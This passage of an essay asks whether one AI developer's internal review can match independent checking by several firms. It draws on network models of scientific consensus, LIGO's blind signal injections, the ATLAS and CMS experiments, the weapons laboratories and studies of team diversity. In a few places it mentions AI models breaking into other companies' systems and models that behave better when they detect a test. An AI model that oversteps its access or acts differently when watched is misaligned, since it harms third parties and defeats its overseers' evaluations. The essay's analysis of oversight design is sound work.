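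This is an illustration, not a measurement of AI firms. The figure of one half comes from drawing the beliefs uniformly, and a firm that is open to new ideas would dismiss good options less often. If each firm wrongly dismisses a good option only one time in ten, a second firm cuts the risk from 10% to 1%. The second firm still helps, but it removes less risk than it would if the chance were one half. Firms' beliefs may also coincide. If the chance of dismissal is one half and there is a 20% chance that the whole industry shares one belief, five firms all dismiss the option in 12.5% of cases, compared with 3% if their beliefs are always separate.

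If four teams in one firm form their views independently, they are as likely to include somebody willing to test the option as four firms with one view each. The single firm also has an advantage once a team succeeds, because that team can show its results to the others, while a competitor might keep them secret. So the number of independently formed views matters more than the number of people or employers. For large communities facing easy choices, it also matters more than the number of links.

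People at Anthropic wrongly believed that its test machines were offline, and their agreement seems to amount to only one independent judgment. Adding more people who shared the belief would not have helped, and neither would better communication among them, since none of them had contrary evidence to pass on.

### When people want to agree

Separate starting beliefs are of little use if people then hide them. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) extends the Bala-Goyal model by making agents want to agree with their neighbours. When choosing between two options, each agent considers how much success it expects from each option, along with a reward for each neighbour who chose that option in the previous round and a penalty for each who chose the other. The better option works 55% of the time and the worse one 50%.

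Ten agents on random networks all ended up with the better option in 96% of runs when the reward for agreeing with neighbours was very small. This fell to 55% when the reward was 0.1 per neighbour, which is large enough for one extra neighbour on the worse option to outweigh the true difference between the two options. In some of the failed runs, every agent used the worse option even though some believed the other was better. With the larger reward, the arrangement of links also mattered more. Agents in a cycle chose the better option in 87% of runs, but those in a wheel did so in only 57%, because the central agent, who influences everyone, is also under the most pressure to agree.

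Agents under strong pressure to conform hardly learned at all. When Weatherall and O'Connor gave groups of ten agents with different initial beliefs three, four or five options, the groups settled on the best one in 34%, 25% and 19% of runs respectively, about as often as if they had chosen at random. Conformity can therefore cancel the benefit a firm gets from hiring people with varied beliefs.

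Separate groups limit this damage, but one group can get stuck on the worse option. Weatherall and O'Connor also tried two tightly knit groups with a single link between them. Under strong conformity, the groups settled on different options in 25% to 50% of runs. If each group chose at random, they would differ half the time and both be wrong a quarter of the time, while a single group would be wrong half the time. So a second group makes it more likely that somebody will keep using the better option. But when the groups split, the member of the mistaken group with the outside link learns which option is better and still uses the worse one to avoid standing out. That member therefore never produces the evidence that would persuade the others.

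A firm could instead try to weaken the pressure to conform. Groups became more likely to form accurate beliefs when agents sometimes ignored their neighbours and acted on their own beliefs, though conformity still did harm in most networks.

People can also end up following one another without any wish to conform. Zollman's 2025 review, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, illustrates this with a bag that contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and then announce which colour they think is more common. Suppose three people have announced red, and you then draw two blue marbles and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two red marbles, so your draw and theirs together are either three all or four to two in favour of red. That announcement alone is enough to make you say red. The second and third add little, because those people may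 have reasoned as you did. Everyone after you says red too, and the agreement may rest on little more than one person's marbles.

In laboratory versions of this game, groups also failed to use all the information their members had. Some participants trusted their own draw over the announcements, which helped the people who came after them. Reviewers who sign off a model one after another are in a similar position if they see earlier verdicts but not the evidence for them. A firm could largely avoid this problem, without needing a competitor, by collecting all the verdicts in writing before sharing any of them.

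### Several groups with a few links between them

A community's structure can fall between a ring and a fully connected network. *Group problem solving* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2024) simulated communities of 3 to 96 agents, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.49. After 2,000 rounds, more links made communities of up to eight agents less accurate. Communities of twelve or more were most accurate when about 35% of the possible links existed. Good results spread too slowly when there were fewer links, and everyone tended to settle too soon when there were more. After 10,000 rounds, the best share of links was closer to 20%, because good results had had more time to spread.

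Their simulations with 48 agents show why average accuracy can mislead. In both very sparse networks and networks with nearly 80% of the possible links, about 80% of agents chose correctly on average. In the sparse networks, most agents were right in nearly every run. In the dense ones, everyone was right in about three-quarters of runs and everyone was wrong in the rest. The dense networks are much worse for finding faults, because in about a quarter of runs nobody is left to object.

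Jonard and colleagues then divided 96 agents into tightly connected groups and moved some of the links at random, so that a few ran between groups. This followed a 2010 model of how people learn in organisations, in which Christina Fang, Jeho Lee and Melissa Schilling examined partly isolated subgroups. In both models the first few links between groups helped a great deal, and later ones added little. In the 2024 simulations, dividing the agents into four to eight groups of 12, 16 or 24 generally worked best, with about a tenth of the links moved.

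This result partly supports both sides. A handful of developers who publish part of their work would fit the description, but Jonard and colleagues point out that a handful of departments in one company would too. Some technology companies already isolate a research team from the rest of the organisation because others might talk it out of its ideas. In the simulations, however, each agent had its own starting belief. If everyone in a department shared one, four departments would provide only four starting beliefs, and if the whole company shared one, dividing it into departments would not add any.

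### Selective reporting

The researchers in these models report all their results. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) looked at what happens when someone with an interest in the outcome shares results selectively. They had in mind the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted real studies that suited it. In their model, a propagandist sees every scientist's results and passes on to policy makers only those that favour the worse option, without faking any. Under many settings, the scientists reached the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite.

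More groups can make this worse. Suppose scientists can run 100 trials a round and the better option works 55% of the time. If ten groups run ten trials each, an average of 2.6 groups per round will see more failures than successes. If two groups run 50 each, an average of about 0.4 groups will. The ten small groups therefore give the propagandist far more material from the same number of trials. Weatherall and colleagues found that policy makers did better when a fixed budget went into a few large studies. Without a propagandist, how scientists divided the budget made no difference to the policy makers' final conclusions.

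Slow agreement can also do harm. The delay that protects scientists from a hasty mistake may give a propagandist more time to find convenient results and mislead the public with them. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner found in 2015 that well-connected scientists cope better when the biased party reports to the scientists themselves, which is the reverse of the Zollman effect.

The model also covers a propagandist who runs the studies as well as choosing which to publish. The propagandist's best tactic is to split the budget into the smallest possible studies and publish only the favorable ones. A developer that runs hundreds of internal tests and publishes a selection could mislead people in the same way, even unintentionally. Adding a second developer would help little if it also published selectively. Outsiders would learn more from one firm that published all its results than from several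 that published only favorable ones.

### What happens with real people

Laboratory experiments only partly support the idea that fewer links help. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008), participants guessed numbers, received a score for each guess and could see their neighbours' scores. In one experiment, group members tended to converge on similar answers even when a different answer was just as good. An earlier paper with the same title (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2005) reported that when scores rose steadily towards a single best answer, groups found it fastest with full information. According to Rosenstock and colleagues, the less connected groups in the 2008 experiments seemed to do better on harder searches. This is roughly what the models predict.

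Later experiments are harder to interpret. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) and Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) put people into networks and asked them to search for good solutions. Zollman counts both among the studies in which limiting information sometimes improved a group's performance by encouraging people to try different things. Jonard and colleagues call the Mason and Watts findings inconclusive. The two readings are similar, since an effect that appears only sometimes is easy to call inconclusive. Jonard and colleagues also describe a 2015 experiment by Jesse Shore, Ethan Bernstein and David Lazer, in which connections could lead people to collect less repetitive information but could also discourage them from exploring new solutions.

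Better experiments might settle that, but not the question about firms. Zollman notes that researchers can rearrange the connections among five or ten people in a laboratory, but that doing so for a thousand would be difficult. In the Bala-Goyal model, the Zollman effect is strongest in small groups, so researchers could infer little about a company with thousands of people from a clear result with ten. It would also help to vary people's starting beliefs. An experimenter could give everyone in one large group the same misleading hint, give each of several smaller groups a different hint, and see how often each arrangement recovers. If shared starting beliefs are the main danger, the groups with different hints should recover more often, even when everyone can see everyone else's results.

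## How have sciences with only a few capable institutions checked their results?

In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) tried to measure how often closely connected groups of biomedical researchers get things wrong in practice, which models of imaginary researchers can't show. They collected published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene in human tissue, and compared 51,292 of them with data from LINCS L1000, a programme in which robots tested thousands of compounds on cells. A claim counted as replicated if the LINCS data showed a change in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

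Most claims had only one supporting paper, so the main analysis used 2,493 claims that several papers supported and that had a consistent effect in the robots' data. For each claim, Danchev and colleagues counted how many of the papers each scientist had written and calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. It is zero if every scientist wrote the same number of papers and rises as a few scientists write a larger share. They also measured how much the papers overlapped in authors, methods and references.

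The odds of replication for the most centralised claims were 0.36 times the odds for the least centralised. For example, a claim with a 75% chance of replicating has odds of 3 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.36 gives 1.08 to 1, or a 52% chance, which is hardly better than random matching. Higher levels of independence were associated with higher odds of replication. Between the lowest and highest values in the data, the odds rose about sixfold for independent authors, sixfold for independent methods and five-and-a-half-fold for independent references. Pairs of papers with an author in common agreed 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for other pairs, but their agreement was weaker evidence because they were less independent.

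*Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (Wu, Li and Evans, 2018) summarised an earlier version of this work and stated that centralised claims replicated less "because their experiments were not independent". The data can't establish that, because nobody assigned claims to centralised or decentralised communities. The cause could run the other way. If other teams test a weak claim, fail to confirm it and don't publish, the original group will be the only one publishing on it. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied across the robots' experiments, but this can't correct for unpublished failures.

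The study also measured overlap between papers rather than between employers, so two groups at one university would count as independent if they had no authors in common. The results are therefore some evidence for having separate teams with separate methods, but they don't show whether those teams need separate owners.

### LIGO's secret signal

The strongest case for internal review comes from physics. LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-wave Observatory, uses detectors in Washington State and Louisiana to search for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space from events such as the merger of two black holes. In 2010 nobody had detected one directly. LIGO was already analysing its data jointly with Virgo, a detector in Italy, so few outsiders could have checked a discovery.

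To test themselves, the collaborations let a few chosen members secretly push the detectors' mirrors in a way that imitated a passing gravitational wave. The analysts had agreed to this but did not know how many false signals there would be, if any. The answer stayed in a sealed envelope until they had finished. An earlier run had used the same rule, according to *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010).

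The two LIGO detectors recorded a strong signal on 16 September 2010. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes how the analysts tested whether noise could have produced it. They shifted one detector's data in time relative to the other's, by more than a gravitational wave would take to travel between the sites, so that any match in the shifted data had to be an accident. By repeating this in steps of five seconds, they turned four months of data into the equivalent of 200,000 years of accidental matches. Five of these matches were at least as strong as the September signal, or one in 40,000 years. Because the search covered six categories of event, they divided by six, which gave about one in 7,000 years.

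The researchers also looked for a fault in the instruments. The Louisiana detector had recorded a loud burst of noise nine seconds before the signal ended, so they removed it, repeated the analysis, and found that the noise and the signal were unrelated. According to LIGO's account, a separate committee reviewed the work, and the members voted unanimously to announce a discovery. On 14 March 2011, with about 300 people in the room and another 100 on video, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was false.

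The exercise could have revealed that the software missed strong signals, that the analysts dismissed them too quickly, or that the procedure broke down somewhere between the first alert and the finished paper. It also worked against wishful thinking. According to slides from LIGO (2017), people who hoped for a Nobel Prize had to consider that the signal might be fake, and people who assumed it was fake had to consider that it might be real. This gave them a real reason to doubt, so nobody had to play devil's advocate.

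The test also exposed a mistake by the people who ran it. They had used old software with two bugs. One made a neutron star and a black hole look like two black holes, and the other put the source in the wrong part of the sky. The analysts couldn't have known this until they compared their answer with the contents of the envelope.

The test could not reveal other kinds of error. The secret signal was a good imitation of a wave, so the analysts were right to accept it, but a group that accepted every strong candidate would also have passed. To test whether the analysts would reject a false alarm, someone would have had to imitate an instrument fault that resembled a wave. The organisers could also only inject the kinds of signal they had thought of. If they and the analysts had shared a wrong theory of what a merger looks like, the analysts would have found the fake signal and might still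 have missed a real one. Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016), in *Validating gravitational-wave detections*, add that pushing a mirror does not affect a detector exactly as a real wave does, although physicists understand the difference well.

One success is also weak evidence of how often a group would succeed. A group would need to find 29 secret signals in a row to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in ten. LIGO could test its software on large numbers of simulated signals, but it could hardly ask hundreds of people to spend six months on each one. Biwer and colleagues report that the upgraded observatory used no secret signals in its first run and had no plans to use them again.

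The injected signals stayed secret only if analysts chose not to look for them. *How we know GW150914 was NOT an injection* (Evans, 2015) notes that such signals are "only blind by convention", because LIGO's control system records them. Evans was checking whether someone had faked the first real detection, and concluded that faking it would have required a conspiracy among the collaboration's most knowledgeable people.

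LIGO's records of its own tests turned out to be incomplete. Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *GW070605*, reanalysed public data from the observatory's early runs with modern software and found what looked like a merger of two neutron stars in June 2007. They estimated that noise would produce such a strong candidate about once in a billion years. But it was a secret test signal that appeared on no list, and it had gone unreported for 18 years. Only one of the detectors in the search had been running, and the software of the time needed at least two. Fong and colleagues found the signal in public data with a new method, but they needed unpublished records of the mirror controls to identify it, so a complete outsider could have found the signal but not explained it.

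LIGO's success may not carry over to a company. Its checks were internal to a collaboration whose members worked for dozens of universities and institutes, not to a single employer, and those members had no product to launch. Anthropic's open internet connection was in some ways an accidental version of the same test, with a real fault instead of a planted one. Unlike LIGO's analysts, though, Anthropic's staff had no warning that there might be anything to find.

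### Two experiments on one collider

Nobody can afford to build a second Large Hadron Collider to check the first, so CERN, the European physics laboratory that runs the collider, has two large general-purpose experiments, ATLAS and CMS, which study collisions at different points on the same ring. They have separate staff and detectors. Popular Science's *Hello, Higgs Boson* (2012) reports that the detectors use different cooling and detection methods and so have different errors. Before the teams announced the Higgs boson in 2012, they kept their results from each other, and friends on the two experiments would have lunch without mentioning the search.

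The two teams still share a collider and the theory they use to predict results. They also designed their detectors with the same simulation code, GEANT, according to an account published by CERN. An error in the beam, the theory or that code could affect both results.

In March 2025 CMS reported finding slightly more pairs of top quarks and antiquarks than expected near the minimum energy needed to make them. CERN Courier's *ATLAS confirms top–antitop excess* (2025) reported in September that ATLAS had found the excess too. CERN's *Bound state, found state* describes the ATLAS work as an independent study that used all the data from the collider's second run. The confirmation is valuable, but the excess is only about 1% of the pairs and ATLAS could measure the relevant mass only to within about 20%, so the result depends heavily on calculations of how many pairs to expect. If both teams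 relied on the same faulty calculation, they could both be wrong.

Agreement can also be a coincidence. In data from 2015, ATLAS and CMS both saw more pairs of photons than expected with a combined mass of about 750 GeV, a possible sign of a new heavy particle. Physicists measure such an excess in standard deviations, and a larger number makes chance a less likely explanation. ATLAS reported up to 3.9 in *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016), and CMS reported 3.4 in *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions* (2016). The figures fell to 2.1 and about 1.6 when each team allowed for the many places where a fluctuation could have appeared.

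That correction is arguably too harsh on the second experiment, because once ATLAS has pointed to 750 GeV, CMS needs to look only there. An excess of 3.4 standard deviations at a mass chosen beforehand would occur by chance about once in 3,000 tries. This made the agreement look impressive, but there was no new particle. In 2016 the teams collected about four to five times as much new data, and *High mass searches in CMS and ATLAS* (2017) reports that neither saw the excess again. The CMS analysis, *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV* (2016), found nothing unusual near 750 GeV. With so many searches under way, a few unlikely coincidences are bound to occur, and CMS had rightly called its excess modest and asked for more data.

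The Tevatron, an older collider near Chicago, provides a clear example of one experiment correcting another. In April 2011 its CDF team reported a possible new particle with a mass near 145 GeV. Two months later the rival DØ team reported no sign of it in its own data. CDF's apparent signal had at first grown stronger with more data, which suggests an error in the analysis, since a chance fluctuation would normally fade. The signal disappeared when CDF improved its treatment of the background and of the particle sprays it was measuring. More data from the same detector could not have corrected the error by itself, but a second team with a different detector exposed it quickly.

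### Two laboratories for one stockpile

The United States set up a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952, partly because the physicist Edward Teller and his allies thought that the first, Los Alamos, was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly. The two laboratories competed to design warheads and built up separate design teams and computer codes, even though the University of California ran both for more than fifty years. This suggests that real rivalry does not require separate employers.

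The laboratories also depend on the same government for money, the same archive of past nuclear tests, and a third laboratory, Sandia, for many of the non-nuclear parts. The archive matters more now because the United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. If both laboratories misread the old tests in the same way, neither can discover the mistake by running a new one.

This made review by the other laboratory more important. In the 1990s, under a programme called dual revalidation, two teams re-examined the W76, a submarine missile warhead that Los Alamos had designed. One team came from the original design laboratories, and the other included Livermore scientists. Livermore could examine its rival's product in detail because the government owned the weapon and could give both teams access to it. Few companies would voluntarily give a competitor that much access.

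A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the arrangement in *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). It thought well of the peer review but worried that the laboratories no longer competed to design and build complete weapons, partly because people who never design anything may become worse at judging other people's designs. It recommended contests that would end in a working prototype but not a nuclear test. Most of what the laboratories find in each other's work is secret, so outsiders can't say how many errors a second laboratory has caught.

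### Twenty-four climate models that count as eight

Research centres around the world run dozens of climate models, but many of them share code, so they provide fewer independent checks than there are models. A climate model combines simulations of the atmosphere, the ocean, sea ice and land, and a centre often writes some of these itself and borrows others. British, French and Italian groups have all used an ocean model called NEMO, for example, and Norway's main climate model took much of its atmosphere code from an American one. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson traced the ancestry of 167 models in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (2023) and sorted them into 12 main families.

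Climate models can share errors even when they share no code, because the groups that build them read the same papers, adjust their models to the same observations and leave out the same processes when computers are too slow to include them. Pennell and Reichler (2011), in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, compared the errors that 24 models made in simulating twentieth-century climate. They estimated that the 24 were equivalent to between 7.5 and 9 independent models, and found that even models from different centres had errors in common.

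One way to make such an estimate starts with a table of the correlations between every pair of models' errors. The eigenvalues of this table, written λ, show how much of the variation belongs to each separate pattern of error. The effective number is

N = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

If the errors are unrelated, the 24 eigenvalues are equal and N is 24. If the errors are identical, only one eigenvalue is above zero and N is 1. When every pair of n models has the same correlation r, this simplifies to

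N = n / (1 + (n − 1)r²)

The formula for averaging judgements, given earlier, has r where this one has r². With 24 models and a correlation of 0.3, the eigenvalue formula gives 7.8, within Pennell and Reichler's range, but the averaging formula gives only 3.0. The eigenvalue formula measures how many different patterns of error the models have, while the averaging formula measures how much more accurate their average is than a single model. So even if 24 models count as eight by the eigenvalue formula, their average could be much less accurate than that of eight independent models.

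Even eight may be too high, because Pennell and Reichler removed the error common to all the models before comparing what was left. Their number measures how much the models differ around that shared error, but not how large it is.

Only observation can show whether climate models that share errors still predict warming correctly. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) checked 17 forecasts of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed, and the number rose to 14 after adjustment for wrong assumptions about factors outside the models, such as future emissions. Models with many errors in common can therefore still be right about the main quantity of interest, although confirming this took decades.

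### What AI developers have

In most of these cases, several teams could examine the same thing, they used at least partly separate methods, and later evidence showed who was right.

| Case | Access to the same object | Separate methods | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIGO's secret signal | Yes, the same data | Partly, within one collaboration | Yes, the envelope |
| ATLAS and CMS | Yes, the same collider | Mostly, with some shared code and theory | Yes, often within a year or so |
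| Los Alamos and Livermore | Yes, through the government | Mostly, with a shared test archive | No explosive test since 1992 |
| Climate models | Yes, the same climate | Partly | Yes, but over decades |
| AI developers | Seldom before release | Partly | For some faults, after release |

AI developers are weakest on access to each other's work. ATLAS can check a claim about the top quark without inspecting the CMS detector, because top quarks behave the same way for everyone. But if a firm claims that its model will not break into other companies' systems, a rival can't check the claim by testing its own model. In this respect AI developers are more like the weapons laboratories, except that they have no common owner to order them to open their work to each other.

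AI developers train different models with different staff, but their methods are only partly separate. For example, Anthropic and Meta relied on the same contractor for some of their safety tests.

Later evidence can reveal common faults in AI models, because users will find them soon after release, but it is much less useful for rare or severe ones. Physicists settled whether the 750 GeV particle existed by collecting more data, which put nobody at risk. The break-ins by Anthropic's models also tested them in the real world, but other people bore the consequences. More testing before release won't necessarily help either, if models behave better when they detect that they are being tested.

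A single firm could copy some of these arrangements. It could plant faults in its test environments, as LIGO planted a signal, and tell its staff that there might be some to find. It could also run two safety teams, as the University of California ran two weapons laboratories, and give them separate tools and full access to each other's models. No two competing AI developers now have that much access to each other's models. The firm would have to make sure that the teams didn't rely on the same contractor, and it would still learn of any mistake they both made only from events in the real world.

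## Can a diverse staff give one firm the independence of several?

A firm might hope to get different methods by hiring different people, without dividing them into rival teams. The best-known argument for this comes from the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, who argued in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) that a team picked at random can do better than a team of the best individual problem solvers. By diversity they meant differences in how people picture a problem and search for an answer. They did not necessarily mean differences in race, gender, age or life experience, according to the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*.

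Fazelpour and Steel (2022), in *Diversity, Trust and Conformity*, describe the model behind the claim. Searchers take turns looking for the highest point on a ring. Each starts where the last one stopped and goes as far as it can, and they continue until none of them can find a higher point.

A small example shows why differences help. Six positions on a ring have the values 3, 5, 8, 2, 10 and 6, in that order, and position 1 follows position 6. One searcher keeps moving one position ahead as long as the value there is higher. Another follows the same rule but moves two positions at a time. The table shows the value each searcher ends up with from each starting position.

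| Searchers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step searcher, alone or with a copy | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 8.3 |
| Two-step searcher, alone or with a copy | 10 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 7.8 |
| One-step searcher, then two-step searcher | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 9.3 |

The one-step searcher does better alone than the two-step searcher, but adding a second copy of it doesn't help because both copies get stuck in the same places. The two-step searcher would help more because it can get from the 8 to the 10. Both kinds of searcher get stuck at position 6, but one that jumped five positions would reach the 10 from there.

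Hong and Page's theorem generalises this. It assumes that searchers never end with a worse answer than they started with, that no kind of searcher always finds the best answer, and that one kind does better on average than any other. It also assumes that wherever a search stops short of the best answer, some kind of searcher can improve on it. If every kind has some chance of being drawn, a large enough random team will almost certainly include them all, and a team that does will always find the best answer. But the same number of top individuals, picked from a big enough pool, will all be copies of the best kind, which sometimes stops short of the best answer.

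### What is left after the criticism

The mathematician Abigail Thompson called these arguments "fundamentally flawed". In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), she judged the theorem trivial and attributed the success of the random teams in Hong and Page's simulations to randomness, not diversity. Kuehn replied in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) that her mathematical objections were wrong, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem holds, but he saw value in her point about randomness. The philosopher Daniel Singer rejected that point in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). The example above supports Singer's view, since nobody drew the successful pair at random.

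Thompson has a stronger case on triviality, because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. For a firm, the important assumption is that somebody can always improve on an imperfect answer. This rules out shared blind spots, which are what critics of internal review worry about. If every available reviewer is stuck at position 6, hiring more of them at random won't help.

Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated Hong and Page's simulations and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity and Democracy*, objected to treating the model's best performers as experts. Hong and Page showed only that picking the best individuals isn't always right, and for some tasks it is. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson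 gives the example of a relay race, where a coach should obviously pick the fastest runners.

A reviewer who is weaker overall can therefore be more useful than a second copy of the best one, if they can make progress where the best one gets stuck. A single firm has some advantage here because its reviewers can take over one another's unfinished work. If the two searchers in the example worked for separate firms and we took the better of their final answers, the average would be 9.0 instead of 9.3. In *Making the Difference*, Page likewise attributes the benefit in problem solving to combining people's tools rather than to a portfolio of separate attempts.

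### Different people, training and beliefs

Staff can differ in age, sex or nationality, in what they have studied, or in the methods they use and which risks they believe are real. These differences often go together, but not always. Two engineers from different continents who learned security testing from the same course may both forget to check whether a test machine is online. People with the same background may still disagree about whether a firm should rely on training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

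People can also agree on the facts and disagree about how much they matter. Most models of scientific communities leave this out, according to *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* (2025), because they assume that scientists with the same evidence will agree on the value of each approach. Suppose two reviewers agree that a model broke a rule in three runs out of a thousand. One thinks that is good enough for release and the other doesn't. More testing might not settle the disagreement, and it might never come up at a firm that hired only people with the first view.

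Most evidence on work teams concerns the differences that are easiest to count. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, combined 2,638 correlations from 615 reports. They classed differences in degrees, education levels, values and personality as cognitive diversity, and differences in function and length of service as job-related diversity. The last column gives the range that should contain 80% of the true correlations across settings.

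| Kind of diversity | Number of correlations | Average correlation with performance | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 2,638 | 0.024 | −0.167 to 0.215 |
| Demographic | 1,105 | 0.014 | −0.178 to 0.205 |
| Cognitive | 747 | 0.020 | −0.171 to 0.212 |
| Job-related | 786 | 0.042 | −0.150 to 0.233 |

These average correlations are tiny. If diversity and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.024 means that a team with above-average diversity has about a 50.8% chance of above-average performance. The chance would be about 45% at the low end of the overall range and 57% at the high end.

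The link between diversity and performance was stronger under some conditions, but no average reached 0.1, the level that Wallrich and colleagues had chosen in advance as substantial. The average was 0.058 for research and development teams, compared with 0.020 for others, and 0.056 where the outcome was creativity or innovation. Cognitive and job-related diversity were more often associated with better performance on complex tasks. The link was also more positive in countries where people defer less to authority. How long a team had existed and how closely its members had to work together made no clear difference. Wallrich and colleagues could not test whether feeling safe to speak up mattered, because too few reports recorded it. That would have been useful to know, since an internal reviewer has to be willing to say that something is wrong.

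The data are correlational, and 43% of them concern top management teams. Researchers also appear to have published significant negative results on demographic diversity less often than positive ones, so the small average for that kind of diversity may be slightly too high.

### Does any of this measure error detection?

A diverse staff can hardly give one firm the independence of several. The outcomes measured for diverse teams include overall performance, productivity, creativity and profit, with no separate category for catching errors. A reviewer who delays a launch to fix a serious flaw could lower the team's measured productivity.

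A very small correlation is also compatible with a large benefit in catching rare faults. Suppose one project in a hundred has a serious flaw, and diverse teams catch 80% of these flaws while uniform teams catch 50%. A flaw then gets through in 0.2% of the diverse teams' projects and 0.5% of the uniform teams'. If half the teams are diverse, the correlation between diversity and avoiding such a failure is only about 0.025, almost the same as the overall average in the meta-analysis. The meta-analysis therefore can't rule out that diverse teams catch more flaws, although this example isn't evidence that they do.

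A few experiments address the question more directly. In *Mere Membership in Racially Diverse Groups Reduces Conformity* (2018), Gaither, Apfelbaum and colleagues put White participants into groups of four in which the other three members worked for the experimenters and kept recommending clearly inferior college applicants. Participants went along with them less often when the group was racially diverse. Gaither and colleagues suggest that people in all-White groups were more likely to reconsider their own decision after hearing the others.

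Fazelpour and Steel describe another experiment, by Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale, in which three members of the same fraternity or sorority discussed a murder mystery before a newcomer joined them. Groups were more likely to name the culprit if the newcomer came from a different fraternity or sorority, but those groups were less confident in their answer and thought they had worked together less well. A firm that judged its review teams by asking them how well they had worked together might therefore break up the better ones.

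These experiments tried to give everyone the same relevant information, so the benefit seems to come from how people treat one another's opinions rather than what they know. However, the samples were small, the tasks were artificial, and people with different identities may still solve problems differently.

Fazelpour and Steel used simulations to avoid that last difficulty. Their agents belong to two social groups that are equally good at the task. One simulation extends Zollman's model with agents who give less weight to results from the other group. When everyone could see everyone's results, moderate distrust made the community more likely to agree on the better option. Severe distrust left it worse off than complete trust. In sparse networks, moderate distrust made little difference to accuracy. Distrust produces the Zollman effect in another way, so its benefit probably also fades on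 easier problems. Fazelpour and Steel warn managers against trying to create distrust.

Their other simulation is about the wish to conform. One option works 51% of the time and the other 50%, and each agent scores an option as

(1 − κ) × (expected success rate) + κ × (own-group members who chose it last time) / (everyone in the community)

Here κ measures how much the agent wants to conform. Suppose all ten members of a uniform community have just chosen the worse option, and one of them works out the true success rates. That agent will switch only if κ is below about 0.0099. If the community is two groups of five, only five people can put pressure on the agent, so the agent will switch at any κ below about 0.0196.

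The results fit this arithmetic. Mixed communities did better than uniform ones when the wish to conform was weak. When it was strong, they often split into two camps along group lines and did worse. But Fazelpour and Steel counted a run as successful only if everybody chose the better option. If the aim is to catch errors, a split may be better than a unanimous mistake.

### How a varied staff becomes uniform

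The agents in these simulations cannot leave, but Fazelpour and Steel point out that real members of a minority may quit if others distrust them, or change to fit in. Firms also choose whom to hire, and interviewers may prefer people who share their view of the job.

Modest preferences of this kind can add up. Suppose half of the qualified applicants doubt a firm's view of which risks matter, but the firm hires two believers for every doubter. If 20% of doubters and 10% of believers leave each year, and hiring continues at a steady rate, the staff will eventually be 80% believers. If another 10% of the doubters adopt the firm's view each year, that share rises to 87.5%. Some may change their minds for good reasons, but others might do so because they are tired of losing the same argument.

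In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), the organisation theorist James March showed how a firm can lose knowledge when its staff learn its views too quickly. His model has many yes-or-no questions about the world. The firm has a "code", the beliefs built into its rules and training, and its employees start with a mixture of true and false beliefs. In each period, employees may replace their own answer to a question with the code's, while the code moves towards the views of employees who have more correct answers than it does.

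The code can learn only from people who still disagree with it. If employees adopt its answers quickly, they adopt its mistakes too, and soon everyone agrees and the code stops improving. When they adopt its answers slowly, more of their knowledge can enter the code first. In March's simulations, faster socialisation left the organisation with less knowledge in the end.

A simplified case with one question and one employee shows how much it can matter how quickly employees adopt the firm's view. The code is wrong and the employee is right. Each year the firm has a 20% chance of learning from her, and if it doesn't, she may adopt its view. If she has a 10% chance of doing so each year, the firm has a 71% chance of eventually learning the truth. If she has a 90% chance, the firm's chance falls to 22%.

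A firm could try to employ some people who are slow to adopt its views. Milosevic (2015), in *Exploration and Exploitation*, a summary of March's paper, explains that slow learners produce most of the extra knowledge while fast learners get most of the benefit. Slow learners are therefore hard to keep, because being slow puts them at a disadvantage. Moderate turnover can also improve what the organisation knows when socialisation is fast. In a later extension of the model, *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a low level of turnover also reduced the damage.

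But the newcomers in March's model bring their own beliefs. A developer benefits much less from turnover if its new hires learned the field from the same papers or come from a rival with the same assumptions, and less still if the people who leave are mainly the doubters. The model also assumes that the organizational code can learn from whoever knows most, which is optimistic because a firm with a hidden flaw may not know which of its employees is right.

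### Variety inside firms and variety between them

Suppose there are 100 researchers and five ways to make a model safe, with 20 researchers in favour of each. They could form five firms, one for each method, or all join one firm and argue about which method to use. The five firms would try all five methods, but the same researchers in one firm would try only one if the firm had to choose a single plan.

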